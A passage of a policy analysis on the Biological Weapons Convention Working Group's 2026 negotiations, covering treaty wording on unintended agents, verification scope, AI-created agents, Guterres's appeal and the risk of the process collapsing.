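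On the justification reading, the word "intentional" is narrower than the duty in Article IV, which also covers unjustified stocks that nobody meant to create. A government that favoured the intention reading might cite the paragraph as evidence that member states were thinking only of deliberate acts. The argument would be weak, because a recommendation to guard against intentional misuse does not make every unintended agent lawful, but it would carry some weight if a Review Conference adopted the wording by consensus. Deleting "intentional" would avoid the problem. Meyer has since shortened the draft and delegates have revised it many times, so the paragraph may not remain in this form.

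The verification section may eventually force member states to discuss the purpose test. In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new talks concentrate on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy stocks. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include the promises of cooperation in Article X. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the Dutch facilitator found a compromise in August that borrowed language from Article I. If the talks go ahead, delegates will have to work out what an inspector should look for, and they can hardly do that without deciding whether a missing justification is enough.

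Governments do not have to wait for those talks. Earlier Review Conferences declared that Article I covers artificially created and altered agents, and the 2027 conference could add that it covers them whether a person or an AI system chose them. A declaration on agents that nobody intended would be more useful but harder to agree on, because member states would have to choose between the two readings.

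### The session of December 2026

The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days left to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message that AI and other innovations were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain and faster to use. "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it," he said, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged delegates to reach consensus that week and asked governments to give the new mechanisms enough staff and money.

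Like Meyer, Guterres was concerned with how AI might help people misuse biology. This is a reasonable priority for governments, since deliberate attacks are the more familiar danger. This focus helps explain why unintended agents have not come up in talks about institutions and budgets.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events doubted that the 2027 conference could achieve much after a failure, because many governments would not want to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum would be better. CBW Events considered the Geneva Protocol of 1925 an obvious choice, because it has no equivalent of Article X to argue over and could support investigations of alleged attacks. But the protocol bans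 only use, so it would not apply to a dangerous agent that an AI system had made but nobody had used.

Delegates had still not agreed on the report when the session opened. They were due to finish on 11 December, three days before the annual meeting of member states, which has to set the dates of the 2027 conference.
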